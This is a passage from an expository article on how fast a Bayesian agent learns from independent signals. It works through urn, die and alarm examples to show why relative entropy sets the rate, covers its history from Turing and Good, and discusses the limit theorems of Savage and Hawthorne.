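# How fast a Bayesian learns from independent signals, and why relative entropy sets the speed

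## States, signals and relative entropy

Bayesian learning is the revision of probabilities in light of evidence, using Bayes' rule. An agent begins with a probability for each way the world might be. After an observation, the agent raises the probability of the possibilities under which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of those under which it was unlikely. If informative observations keep coming, the agent's probability concentrates on the true possibility. In the simplest setting, the odds against each false possibility grow exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

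### The model

A *state* is one of the possible ways the world might be. Exactly one state is true, and the others are *rival* states. The agent's *prior* is a set of probabilities, one for each state, adding up to 1. The agent never observes the state, only a series of *signals*, each drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state. The agent knows which distribution goes with which state, but not which state is true.

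The statistician I. J. Good gives a small example in *Weight of Evidence*. A die is either fair, with a 1/6 probability of showing a six, or loaded, with a 1/3 probability. The two states are fair and loaded, and the signal is whether a throw shows a six.

The signals are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) given the state, which means that in any one state they are independent of one another and all have the same distribution. They are not independent for an agent who does not know the state. Suppose the agent thinks the two states equally probable. The probability of a six on the first throw is then 1/4. If a six comes up, the loaded die becomes more probable, and the probability of a six on the second throw rises to 5/18, or about 0.28. If the first throw left the probability of a six on the second unchanged, it would carry no information about the die.

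Draws from an urn also fit the model if the agent puts each ball back before the next draw, as in Tamuz's lecture notes, *The Value and Cost of Information* (2026). Tamuz adds the technical condition that any signal that can occur in one state can occur in the others. Without it, a single signal could rule out a state permanently, and there would be no meaningful speed of learning for that state.

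### Odds and log odds

By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability for a state after a signal is the prior probability of the state, times the probability of the signal in that state, divided by the overall probability of the signal. The divisor is the same for every state. So if the agent compares two states by taking the ratio of their probabilities, it cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

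The *posterior odds* are the ratio of the agent's probabilities for the two states after the signal, and the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal in one state divided by its probability in the other. Both definitions apply to any pair of states, however many others there are.

Alan Turing used the rule in this form to break ciphers during the Second World War, calling it the "factor principle". He illustrated it with invented statistics in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime manuscript typeset decades later. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts are respectively 8/3, 12/5 and 10 times as probable under heart failure as under other causes. If they are independent given heart failure, and also given any other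 cause, the factors multiply to 64, and the posterior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

Cipher problems could involve thousands of such factors, and Turing therefore worked with their logarithms, which add. For i.i.d. signals x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with distribution P in one state and Q in the other, the rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log (P(x₁)/Q(x₁)) + … + log (P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ))

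A running total starts at the prior log-odds, and each signal adds its own *log-likelihood ratio*. The order of the signals doesn't affect the final total.

An agent who assigns probability 0.9 to the die being fair has odds of 9 to 1, or natural log odds of 2.20. A six is half as probable with the fair die as with the loaded one, so it adds ln(1/2), or −0.69, to the log odds. Any other face adds ln(5/4), or +0.22. If the throws come out six, six, three, six, the log odds go from 2.20 to 1.50, 0.81, 1.03 and 0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58 that the die is fair.

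Log odds also give a better scale for speed than probabilities do. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, an agent starts at 50% and receives five independent signals, each favouring a hypothesis by 2 to 1. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, in ever smaller steps, even though the signals are equally strong. The log odds rise by the same amount each time, because exponential growth in the odds is linear growth in the log odds. Log odds also have no upper or lower limit. A prior probability of zero corresponds to log odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can change.

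### The average signal

A single log-likelihood ratio can fall on either side of zero. Over many signals what counts is its average, and the average depends on which state the signals come from. Relative entropy is this average when they come from P:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible signals x, and for signals on a continuous scale an integral takes its place. In words, D(P||Q) is the amount that a signal from P adds, on average, to the log odds of P over Q. Many authors call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the die, with P as the fair distribution and Q as the loaded one, the ingredients are these:

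| Throw | Probability if fair | Probability if loaded | Log-likelihood ratio, fair over loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 | −0.693 |
| Any other face | 5/6 | 2/3 | +0.223 |

The average is (1/6)(−0.693) + (5/6)(0.223), or about 0.070. The order of the two distributions matters because the average is weighted by the probabilities in the first one. If the die is loaded, each throw adds an average of about 0.082 to the log odds that it is loaded.

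These figures are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the *bit*, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. A nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, bits, so a throw of the fair die, at 0.070 nats, provides about 0.10 bits on average. Turing had his own unit, the *deciban*. Evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, and a bit is about 3.01 decibans. Good estimated that a deciban is roughly the smallest amount of evidence that human judgement can perceive, and the average throw of this die provides less than a third of that.

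### Why the average is never negative

Relative entropy is zero when P and Q are the same distribution and positive in every other case. The proof rests on Jensen's inequality. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, and for any function of that shape the average of the function is at most the function of the average. Applied to the ratio Q(x)/P(x), with x coming from P, this gives

−D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ ln Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x)) = ln Σ Q(x) = ln 1 = 0

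The logarithm is strictly concave, so the two sides are equal only if Q(x)/P(x) is the same for every signal x. P and Q each sum to 1, so this ratio must be 1, which makes P and Q identical.

One step in the calculation shows that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, which Turing found curious. Good checks this on the die. If the die is fair, a throw multiplies the odds of loadedness by 2 with probability 1/6 and by 4/5 with probability 5/6, and (1/6)(2) + (5/6)(4/5) = 1. The odds of loadedness still tend to fall over many throws, because the factors multiply rather than add. Six throws with one six, the typical proportion for a fair die, multiply the odds by 2 × (4/5)⁵, or about 0.66. The average logarithm of the factor is therefore negative, even though the average factor is 1.

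Turing pointed out the inequality to Good in 1941, in the form that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. The algebra was older, and Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces it to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs in 1902. Good was interested in its meaning for inference. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, which the US National Security Agency later released, he concluded that looking at new evidence can never be wrong in expectation, if one ignores the cost of looking. The expected gain is zero only when the experiment is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

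### From the average to the actual run

The averages above are taken over everything that might happen, but an agent sees one particular series of signals. The strong law of large numbers connects the two. If random quantities are independent and have the same distribution with a finite mean, then with probability 1 the average of the first n of them converges to that mean as n grows.

"With probability 1" allows exceptions. A fair die could show a six on every throw forever, and the proportion of sixes would then never approach 1/6. But the sequences on which the average does not converge to the mean have a combined probability of zero, which is what "almost every sequence" means. The law is called "strong" because it is about whole infinite sequences. The corresponding weak law is only that the average at any one large n is probably close to the mean.

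Given the state, the log-likelihood ratios of i.i.d. signals are also i.i.d., so the law applies to them. Tamuz uses it to derive the exponential growth of the odds in a couple of lines.

The law holds only in the long run, though, and the average over a short run can be far from its expected value. For the fair die, a single throw adds 0.070 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, nearly five times as large. Over a hundred throws the standard deviation of the average is about 0.034, still half the mean, and over ten thousand it is 0.0034. Turing met the same difficulty in codebreaking. He found that if the total weight of evidence has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, its variance in natural units is twice its mean. Good applies this to evidence with an expected value of 16 decibans, a factor of 40 in favour of the truth. He finds about one chance in six that the actual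 factor will be below 2.5, and one chance in 740 that the evidence will favour the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1.

### Where the tools came from

Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, find that Johann Lambert measured evidence by a likelihood ratio in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli did so in 1777, long before Turing and Good. The philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing arrived at the logarithmic version independently in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Good was his main statistical assistant. The codebreakers entered their scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, which gave the units "ban" and "deciban" their names. Good recalled that when he told Turing the factor principle was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing replied, "I suppose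 so".

Good published the idea in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He credited Turing but did not mention the ciphers, which were still secret. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, Good also left out Banbury and presented the unit as borrowed from acoustics, by analogy with the decibel.

The now standard name comes from a paper published the following year, Kullback and Leibler's *On information and sufficiency* (1951), which generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information from his theory of communication. Their quantity was the mean information per observation for discriminating between two hypotheses, which is Good's expected weight of evidence. They too were working as cryptanalysts, according to The Grand Locus' blog post *Focus on* (2019). Good disliked the word "information" for the log factor because it suggested that the idea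 came from Shannon, when codebreakers had been using log factors well before Shannon published.

Turing had already used the average in codebreaking. He calculated the expected weight of evidence to judge whether a procedure was worth running, and pointed out that one could estimate beforehand how many trials it would take to reach a given threshold.

### Two meanings of "exponentially fast"

An estimate like Turing's concerns how quickly evidence builds up, which is different from how quickly mistakes become rare. The claim that a Bayesian learns exponentially fast can refer to either. On almost every sequence of signals, the odds against a rival state grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the relative entropy between the true distribution and the rival's. The chance of error is the probability, before any signals arrive, that an agent who has to act after n of them will choose wrongly.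 It also falls exponentially, but at a slower rate called the Chernoff information. The rates differ because misleading runs of signals cause the wrong decisions but become too rare to affect the long-run growth of the odds on almost every sequence. Tamuz derives both rates, and only the one for beliefs can depend on which state is true.

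## Two urns: why the odds against the false state grow exponentially

Two urns hold ten balls each. The red urn has six red balls and four green ones, and the green urn has four red and six green. An agent faces one of the urns without knowing which, and repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Tamuz uses the same urns to illustrate a signal that points to the right state six times in ten. Suppose the agent faces the red urn.

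A red ball is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as probable from the red urn as from the green urn, so each red ball multiplies the odds on the red urn by 1.5. Each green ball divides them by 1.5. A red ball and a green ball therefore cancel out, and all that matters about a series of draws is how far the reds are ahead:

posterior odds = prior odds × 1.5^(reds − greens)

An agent who starts at even odds and draws seven reds and three greens ends at odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. So does an agent who draws 502 reds and 498 greens, because reds outnumber greens by four in both cases, even though the proportions are very different.

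### The growth rate

On the log scale, a red ball adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, and a green ball subtracts the same amount. With the red urn, the average draw adds

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081

This is the relative entropy D(P||Q) in nats, where P is the distribution of colours in the red urn and Q the distribution in the green one. In bits it is 0.117.

After n draws, the log odds are the prior log odds plus n of these steps. Dividing by n gives

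(log posterior odds)/n = (log prior odds)/n + average step

The prior log odds are fixed, so the first term on the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The steps are i.i.d. with mean 0.081, so by the strong law of large numbers their average converges to 0.081 on almost every sequence. The log odds per draw therefore converge to D(P||Q).

The same proof works for any two states and any set of possible signals, as long as D(P||Q) is finite. When the set of signals is finite, D(P||Q) is infinite only if a signal that can occur in the true state is impossible in the rival.

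On almost every sequence of draws, the log odds per draw eventually stay within any small margin of the average rate. With a margin of 0.01, the log odds stay between 0.071n and 0.091n, so the odds stay between e^(0.071n) and e^(0.091n) and grow exponentially. At the average rate, the odds double every eight or nine draws and grow tenfold every 28. The agent's probability for the green urn is 1 divided by (1 + odds), so it falls at the same rate.

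Economists use this learning rate as a benchmark for slower kinds of learning. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) compares observers who see the signals themselves with observers who see only what other people decided. The log-likelihood ratio grows linearly for observers who see the signals, at a rate equal to the relative entropy, and always more slowly for those who see only decisions.

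### How far a single run strays

The step has a standard deviation of 0.397, almost five times its mean. Over n draws the mean total grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √n. From even prior odds, the log odds develop as follows:

| Draws | Mean log odds | Standard deviation | Standard deviation of log odds per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.040 |
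| 1,000 | 81 | 12.6 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 811 | 39.7 | 0.004 |

The median result of 100 draws is 60 reds and 40 greens, a lead of 20 balls, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The number of reds has a standard deviation of about five, and five more or fewer reds changes the lead by ten. An agent who draws one standard deviation fewer reds has odds of only about 60 to 1, while one who draws one standard deviation more has odds of about 180,000 to 1. By the central limit theorem, the number of reds is approximately normal for large n, so roughly a third of runs fall outside this range.

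The mean of the odds themselves is a poor guide to what an agent should expect. After 100 draws it is about 5 million to 1, some 1,500 times the median, because a few runs with very high odds pull it up.

As the last two columns of the table show, more draws bring the log odds per draw closer to D, but the total log odds tend to get further from nD. After 100 draws, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 50. After 10,000 draws, the factor is about 10¹⁷. So when we say "the odds grow exponentially at rate D", we mean that D is the exponent's average growth per draw, and the odds themselves can still be far from e^(nD).

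The law of the iterated logarithm gives the size of the largest swings. Wolpert applies it to the log-likelihood ratio, treated as a random walk, in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference*. With probability 1, the walk keeps returning to distances of about σ√(2n ln ln n) on either side of its mean, where σ is the standard deviation of one step. For any fixed percentage, however small, the walk eventually stops exceeding this distance by more than that percentage. For the urns at 10,000 draws, the distance is about 84, against a mean of 811. The distance grows more slowly than n, so even the largest swings eventually become small compared with the accumulated evidence.

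### What the prior costs

The prior sets where the log odds start but doesn't affect the steps. QuantEcon's online lecture *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning* illustrates this with the same simulated signals and two priors, 0.2 and 0.8. The two log odds start ln 16, or 2.77, apart and stay that far apart, but the probabilities converge. In the urn example, after a typical 100 draws, a prior of 0.2 for the red urn gives a posterior of 0.9988, and a prior of 0.8 gives 0.99992.

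An agent who initially gives the red urn one chance in a million starts 13.8 nats below even odds. At 0.081 nats per draw, it takes about 170 draws to reach even odds. With a prior of one in a trillion, it would take about 340. Squaring the initial odds against the truth only doubles the delay, so even a very low prior on the truth slows learning only modestly, unless that prior is exactly zero.

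Wolpert turns this into a formula: the expected number of draws needed to reach a given posterior probability is the required gain in log odds divided by the relative entropy. To get from even odds to 99%, the agent must gain ln 99, or 4.6 nats, which takes about 57 draws. The exact average is 60, because the odds move in jumps and first exceed 99 to 1 when the reds are 12 ahead, at 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. The reds gain one-fifth of a ball per draw on average. If the agent starts at one in a million, the average rises to 230 draws.

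The agent may revise the prior if new arguments change their view of how plausible each state was to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), such revisions do no harm unless they push the prior probability of the truth towards zero too quickly. To cancel the evidence in the urn example, the revisions would have to keep cutting the prior odds on the red urn by about 8% per draw, indefinitely.

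### An average that stays at 1

Now invert the likelihood ratio, so that the false state is over the true one. Each draw from the red urn multiplies this ratio by 2/3 with probability 0.6 and by 3/2 with probability 0.4, so the average factor is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Turing noticed that the average factor for a false hypothesis is always 1. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product of the factors is the product of their averages, so the ratio has a mean of exactly 1 after any number of draws.

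Yet the ratio tends to zero on almost every sequence, because its logarithm falls by an average of 0.081 per draw in the long run. After 100 draws, its median is 1/3,300. A few unusual runs keep the mean from falling too. Greens outnumber reds in about 1.7% of runs of 100 draws from the red urn, and those runs contribute about 97% of the mean.

Multiplying a run's probability under the red urn by its likelihood ratio gives its probability under the green urn. The share of the mean that comes from any group of runs is therefore the probability that the green urn would produce one of them. Runs with more greens than reds account for 97% of the mean because the green urn produces such runs 97% of the time. As n grows, the runs typical of the green urn become rarer under the red urn, and their likelihood ratios become correspondingly larger. Their contribution to the mean approaches 1 while their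 probability under the red urn approaches zero. The ratio for any particular sequence drawn from the red urn still almost certainly ends up near zero.

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example. The likelihood ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who stakes everything on each round at fair odds, and so breaks even on average but is almost certain to be ruined.

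The martingale property also lets Wolpert bound the chance that a Bayesian ever becomes strongly convinced of something false. By an inequality due to Joseph Doob, the probability that a positive martingale starting at 1 ever reaches b is at most 1/b. So if the agent starts at even odds, the chance that its posterior probability for the true state ever falls to 1% is at most 1/99, however many draws it makes.

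For the urns, we can calculate the chance exactly. Let f be the probability that, from any point, the greens ever gain one ball on the reds. Either the next ball is green, with probability 0.4, or it is red and the greens must then gain two balls, which has probability f². So f = 0.4 + 0.6f², and the solution that fits a walk that drifts upward is f = 2/3. The greens get k balls ahead at some point with probability (2/3)^k, and the odds on the green urn are then 1.5^k. Doob's bound is therefore exact for every value the odds can take. For example, the odds on the green urn reach 130 to 1 at some point in one run out of 130.

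Wolpert contrasts this with the p-value of classical statistics, which is the probability of getting data at least as unfavourable to a hypothesis as those observed, if the hypothesis is true. A researcher who keeps collecting data and recalculating the p-value will, with probability 1, eventually see values as close to zero as they like, even when the hypothesis is true. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, though the wait can be extremely long because ln ln n grows slowly.

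The posterior probability is also a martingale, but only under the agent's own beliefs. An agent with even odds will have a probability of 0.6 for the red urn after drawing a red ball and 0.4 after drawing a green one. The agent thinks the two colours equally likely, so it expects an average posterior of 0.5, the same as its prior. If the urn is red, the chance of drawing a red ball is actually 60%, and the true average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. In the long run, an agent who gives a state probability 0.3 expects a 30% chance of becoming certain of it and a 70% chance of ruling it out. QuantEcon simulated 10,000 series of 500 signals from the beliefs of an agent with that prior, and the posterior ended at 1 in 29.9% of them and at 0 in the others.

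### Savage's claim and two objections

L. J. Savage used the two-state argument to support a general claim about learning from experience. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a person who is about to observe a long series of i.i.d. signals with finitely many possible values. Savage calls relative entropy "information" and writes it as I. He uses the weak law of large numbers to show that, for any small ε, the likelihood ratio in favour of the truth after n signals exceeds e^(n(I − ε)) with probability tending to 1. He then uses the inequality that makes relative entropy non-negative to show that I is positive.

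The result fails if the person gives the true state a prior probability of zero, or if the two states produce signals with the same distribution. With a finite number of states, the argument applies to each pair, so the posterior probability of the truth very probably ends up close to 1. Savage concludes that anyone who sees enough informative signals is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth", and that they know this in advance.

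The philosopher Clark Glymour thought the second half of that conclusion exposed a limit of the theorem. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) argues that the theorem shows only that a Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth, not that the Bayesian will reach it, because Savage treats all probabilities, including the probability of success, as degrees of belief. The result may reassure people who are already Bayesians, Glymour writes, but it is "hardly grounds for conversion". He also agrees with the philosopher Mary Hesse that the theorem's assumptions do not hold even approximately in real science.

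Whether Glymour is right depends on what the 0.6 in the urn example is. If it is the actual proportion of red balls, and the agent really draws at random, then the theorem gives how often agents in this position will succeed, regardless of their confidence in Bayes' rule. If 0.6 is only the agent's opinion about the urn, Glymour is right, and the agent could be confidently wrong. So the theorem justifies confidence in the updating if the agent's account of how each state produces signals is correct, but it can't justify that account.

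The other objection is that the limit theorem doesn't show how long learning takes. A limit depends only on what happens eventually, so a proof that the odds tend to infinity is compatible with any behaviour over the first thousand or million draws. Suppose the urns had 50.1% and 49.9% red balls. Savage's results would still hold, but D would be about 0.000008, and the agent would typically need more than 850,000 draws to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. A person with time for only a few hundred draws would learn almost nothing.

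### Guarantees for a finite number of draws

James Hawthorne replies to the objection about time in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, arguing that there is no need to wait for an infinite long run. His Probabilistic Refutation Theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the evidence will count heavily against a false hypothesis after a given number of observations. (The theorem is in the version of the entry archived in 2021, and the current version is organised differently.)

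Hawthorne defines the "quality of the information" from an observation as the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio for the true hypothesis over the false one. The *expected quality of information* (EQI) is the average of this quantity when the true hypothesis holds, which is the relative entropy in bits. The observations must be independent given each hypothesis, but they can be of different kinds, in which case EQI is the average over all of them.

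The theorem has two other ingredients. One is a small number ε, the level below which the likelihood ratio of false over true is to fall. The other is a number γ, which limits how much a single observation can count against the false hypothesis. Every outcome that can occur under the true hypothesis must be at least γ times as probable under the false one, and γ itself must be less than 1/e², or about 0.135. Then, as long as EQI is greater than −(log₂ ε)/n,

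probability that the ratio is below ε > 1 − (1/n) × (log₂ γ)² / (EQI + (log₂ ε)/n)²

The prior doesn't appear in the formula. Hawthorne's entry emphasizes this because it lets statisticians who reject prior probabilities accept the theorem too. The theorem also avoids probabilities of probabilities, which were part of Glymour's complaint. It is only about how probable certain outcomes are if a given hypothesis is true.

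For the urns, take n = 1,000, ε = 1/1,024 and γ = 1/8. EQI is 0.117, (log₂ γ)² is 9, and (log₂ ε)/n is −0.01. The guaranteed probability is

1 − 9/(1,000 × 0.107²) ≈ 0.21

This is a very weak guarantee. The ratio is below 1/1,024 whenever the reds are at least 18 ahead, and after 1,000 draws from the red urn they are 200 ahead on average. Under the binomial distribution, the actual chance of falling short is between two and three in a billion. Below about 820 draws the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing, although a typical run passes the 1/1,024 mark after about 85 draws.

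Hawthorne acknowledges that the bound is "overly cautious", and his proof shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of the Non-Falsifying Refutation Theorem*, which uses an earlier name for the result, derives it from Chebyshev's inequality. That inequality limits the probability that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean to at most 1/k². The general version of the theorem uses the actual variance of the log-likelihood ratio, while the simpler version above replaces it with (log₂ γ)², which is never smaller. For the urns, the variance is 0.33 and the replacement is 9, about 27 times as large. Raising γ to its upper limit of 0.135 would only increase the guarantee to 0.27.

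Using the actual variance raises the bound to about 0.97. After 1,000 draws, the evidence averages 117 bits with a standard deviation of about 18. A ratio of 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits, which is 5.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the bound is 1 − 1/5.9², or about 0.97.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, including some with much heavier tails than a sum of independent bounded steps can have. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality is designed for such sums. If n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their total falls t or more below its expected value is at most exp(−2t²/n). If each red ball counts as 1 and each green ball as 0, the expected total for 1,000 draws is 600. The likelihood ratio is still 1/1,024 or more after those draws only if 508 or fewer balls are red, which is at least 92 below the expected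 total. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a shortfall is at most exp(−2 × 92²/1,000), which is less than one in 22 million.

The differences are just as large if one asks how many draws it takes to have a 95% chance of a ratio below 1/1,024:

| Method | Guaranteed probability at 1,000 draws | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne's theorem, γ = 1/8 | 0.21 | about 13,300 |
| The same theorem with the actual variance | 0.97 | about 640 |
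| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.99999995 | about 290 |
| Exact calculation | 0.999999997 | about 200 |

The exact calculation is easy for two known urns, so there is no reason to use any of the bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about any specific pair of hypotheses. The theorem adds an assurance that holds before anyone has chosen a pair, and a loose bound is enough for that.

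The reply does answer the objection that convergence results are only about infinity, but its guarantee depends on EQI. For the urns with 50.1% and 49.9% red balls, EQI is about 0.00001 bits, and even by the exact calculation, success takes hundreds of thousands of draws. Because two states can be arbitrarily similar, no fixed number of draws is enough for every pair. An agent can calculate how many draws are enough only after settling how different the signals are.

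## A machine alarm: why the speed depends on which state is true

Swapping the colours turns one urn into the other, so the agent learns equally fast whichever urn it faces. Most pairs of states lack this symmetry. Suppose an agent repeatedly checks a machine that is either faulty or sound. On each check, independently of the others, an alarm goes off with probability 10% if the machine is faulty and 1% if it is sound.

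| Result of a check | Probability if faulty | Probability if sound | Log-likelihood ratio, faulty over sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.10 | 0.01 | +2.303 |
| Silence | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.095 |

An alarm multiplies the odds on a fault by 10, and a silent check divides them by 1.1. The state of the machine has no effect on these factors, only on how often each result occurs:

D(faulty||sound) = 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144

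D(sound||faulty) = 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.071

The convergence proof for the urns applies whichever state is true, so the agent learns that the machine is faulty about twice as fast as it learns that the machine is sound. At these average rates, gaining the 4.6 nats needed to move from even odds to 99% confidence in the true state takes about 32 checks if the machine is faulty and 64 if it is sound.

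### A rare, strong signal and a frequent, weak one

One alarm adds 2.30 nats to the log odds on a fault, more than 24 silent checks take away. Ten checks of a faulty machine typically produce one alarm and nine silent checks, and the silent checks together subtract 0.86 nats. A hundred checks of a sound machine typically produce one false alarm and 99 silent checks, and the silent checks together subtract 9.44 nats.

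Silence is weak evidence of soundness because even a faulty machine is silent 90% of the time. A silent check can multiply the odds on soundness by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, even if a sound machine never raises an alarm. An alarm can be arbitrarily strong evidence of a fault, because the probability of an alarm in a sound machine can be arbitrarily small.

The faster learning is also more erratic. After 100 checks of a faulty machine, the log odds for the truth have risen by 14.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. For a sound machine the figures are 7.1 and 2.4. Evidence of a fault arrives in occasional jumps with slow declines between them, while evidence of soundness builds up steadily apart from a rare setback. (The chance of a wrong decision after a fixed number of checks is a separate matter, and its error exponent is the same for both states.)

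The agent can take longer to reach a conclusion in the state with the higher rate, because the prior may favour the other state. If one machine in a hundred is faulty, the agent starts 4.6 nats below even odds on a fault. With a faulty machine, it needs about 32 checks to reach even odds and another 32 to be 99% sure of the fault. With a sound machine, it is 99% sure the machine is sound before the first check.

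### White swans

*The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) uses signals of this kind to model Karl Popper's contrast between verification and falsification. In Popper's example, no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. In the model, if nonwhite swans exist, an observer sees one with a small probability ε. If all swans are white, the observer mistakenly reports a nonwhite one with probability ε². When ε is 0.1, these probabilities are 10% and 1%, the same as in the machine alarm example.

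As ε shrinks, the ratio between the two relative entropies grows without limit, roughly in proportion to ln(1/ε). When ε is 0.001, each observation provides 0.0059 nats on average if nonwhite swans exist and 0.0010 nats if they don't, a ratio of about six.

In this model, silent checks can slowly verify that the machine is sound. Each one multiplies the odds on a sound machine by only 1.1, but a hundred in a row multiply them by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Pomatto and colleagues describe the experiment as able to reject the hypothesis that all swans are white but not to verify it, because an observation without a nonwhite swan barely changes beliefs. This is right for a single observation but not for a long series of them.

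This result depends on the model fixing how often a nonwhite swan would appear if there were any. The alternative to Popper's hypothesis is the vaguer claim that nonwhite swans exist somewhere, perhaps in tiny numbers. Until the agent assigns probabilities to how rare they might be, there is no definite answer to how strongly a white swan counts against that claim.

### An alarm that never sounds by mistake

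Now reduce the false-alarm rate and leave the faulty machine as it was:

| False-alarm rate | Nats per check if faulty | Nats per check if sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| One in a million | 1.056 | 0.105 |
| Zero | infinite | 0.105 |

Each tenfold reduction in the false-alarm probability adds 2.30 nats to the evidence from an alarm. A faulty machine sounds the alarm in one check out of ten, so the learning rate when the machine is faulty rises by about 0.23 nats per check. The learning rate when the machine is sound soon levels off, because a silent check provides at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, of evidence.

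If a sound machine never sounds the alarm, a single alarm reduces the agent's probability that the machine is sound to zero. The alarm's log-likelihood ratio is infinite, and so is D(faulty||sound). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states the general convention that D(P||Q) is infinite whenever an event with positive probability under P has probability zero under Q.

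The agent still has to wait for the alarm. A faulty machine stays silent through n checks with probability 0.9ⁿ. The first alarm takes ten checks on average, but just under 5% of faulty machines are still silent after 29. During the wait, the agent's beliefs move in the wrong direction, since each silent check multiplies the odds on soundness by 1.11. After 29 silent checks, an agent who started at even odds would put the odds on soundness at about 21 to 1. The first alarm would then make the agent certain of a fault.

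An infinite learning rate doesn't mean instant learning, because the log odds per check are infinite only once the first alarm sounds, and that could happen on the third check or the three-hundredth.

For a sound machine, the relative entropy remains finite. Verdú (2024) derives a lower bound on it in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*. If the rival state gives probability δ to signals that can't occur in the true state, each signal provides on average at least ln(1/(1 − δ)) nats of evidence against the rival. When δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.105 nats, the value in the table. The relative entropy equals the bound here because silence is the only signal a sound machine gives.

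Assuming a false-alarm rate of zero is risky in practice. If the true rate is one in a million and the agent treats it as zero, a single false alarm will leave the agent permanently certain of a fault that doesn't exist. An agent who uses the correct rate multiplies the odds on a fault by 100,000 after an alarm, which is enough for most purposes. About 110 silent checks would cancel that increase.

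### Hawthorne's Falsification Theorem

Hawthorne's guarantee for a finite number of draws, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't apply to decisive signals, because they make the relative entropy infinite. A separate result, the Falsification Theorem, covers them.

Suppose the evidence includes m observations, independent given each hypothesis, on which the false hypothesis could be refuted outright. On each of them, if the true hypothesis holds, there is a probability of at least δ of an outcome that is impossible under the false one. Then

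probability that the evidence refutes the false hypothesis outright ≥ 1 − (1 − δ)^m

Each observation fails to refute the false hypothesis with probability at most 1 − δ, so by independence all m fail to refute it with probability at most (1 − δ)^m. Adding other evidence of any kind does not weaken this guarantee.

Hawthorne's example has δ = 0.1 and m = 19, which gives 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 0.865. This is also the probability that a faulty machine sounds its alarm within 19 checks. This bound is exact if every observation has a probability of exactly δ of refuting the false hypothesis, whereas the bound for ordinary statistical evidence was very loose for the urns.

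The crucial experiment is at one extreme, where δ is 1 and a single observation is enough. Hawthorne's example of proton decay is near the other. One theory gives each proton a tiny probability of decaying in a given year, and its rival implies that protons never decay. If the first theory is true, people who watch trillions of protons for long enough will almost surely detect a decay and refute the rival.

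If a proton decays with probability p each year, a 95% chance of at least one decay takes about 3/p proton-years of observation, or 3 trillion if p is one in a trillion. The relative entropy is infinite for every positive p, so we can't use it to work out the wait, which depends on δ and the number of observations. If nothing decays in that time, the likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of the rival theory that protons never decay. This doesn't rule out decay, because if protons can decay, seeing none is improbable but still possible, however long we watch.

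### Adding a source

An agent can learn faster by adding a second source of evidence. Suppose the agent also feels the machine's casing, which is warm in 60% of checks if the machine is faulty and 40% if it is sound. These are the urn probabilities again, so the casing provides 0.081 nats per check in either state. If it is independent of the alarm given the state, the relative entropies add:

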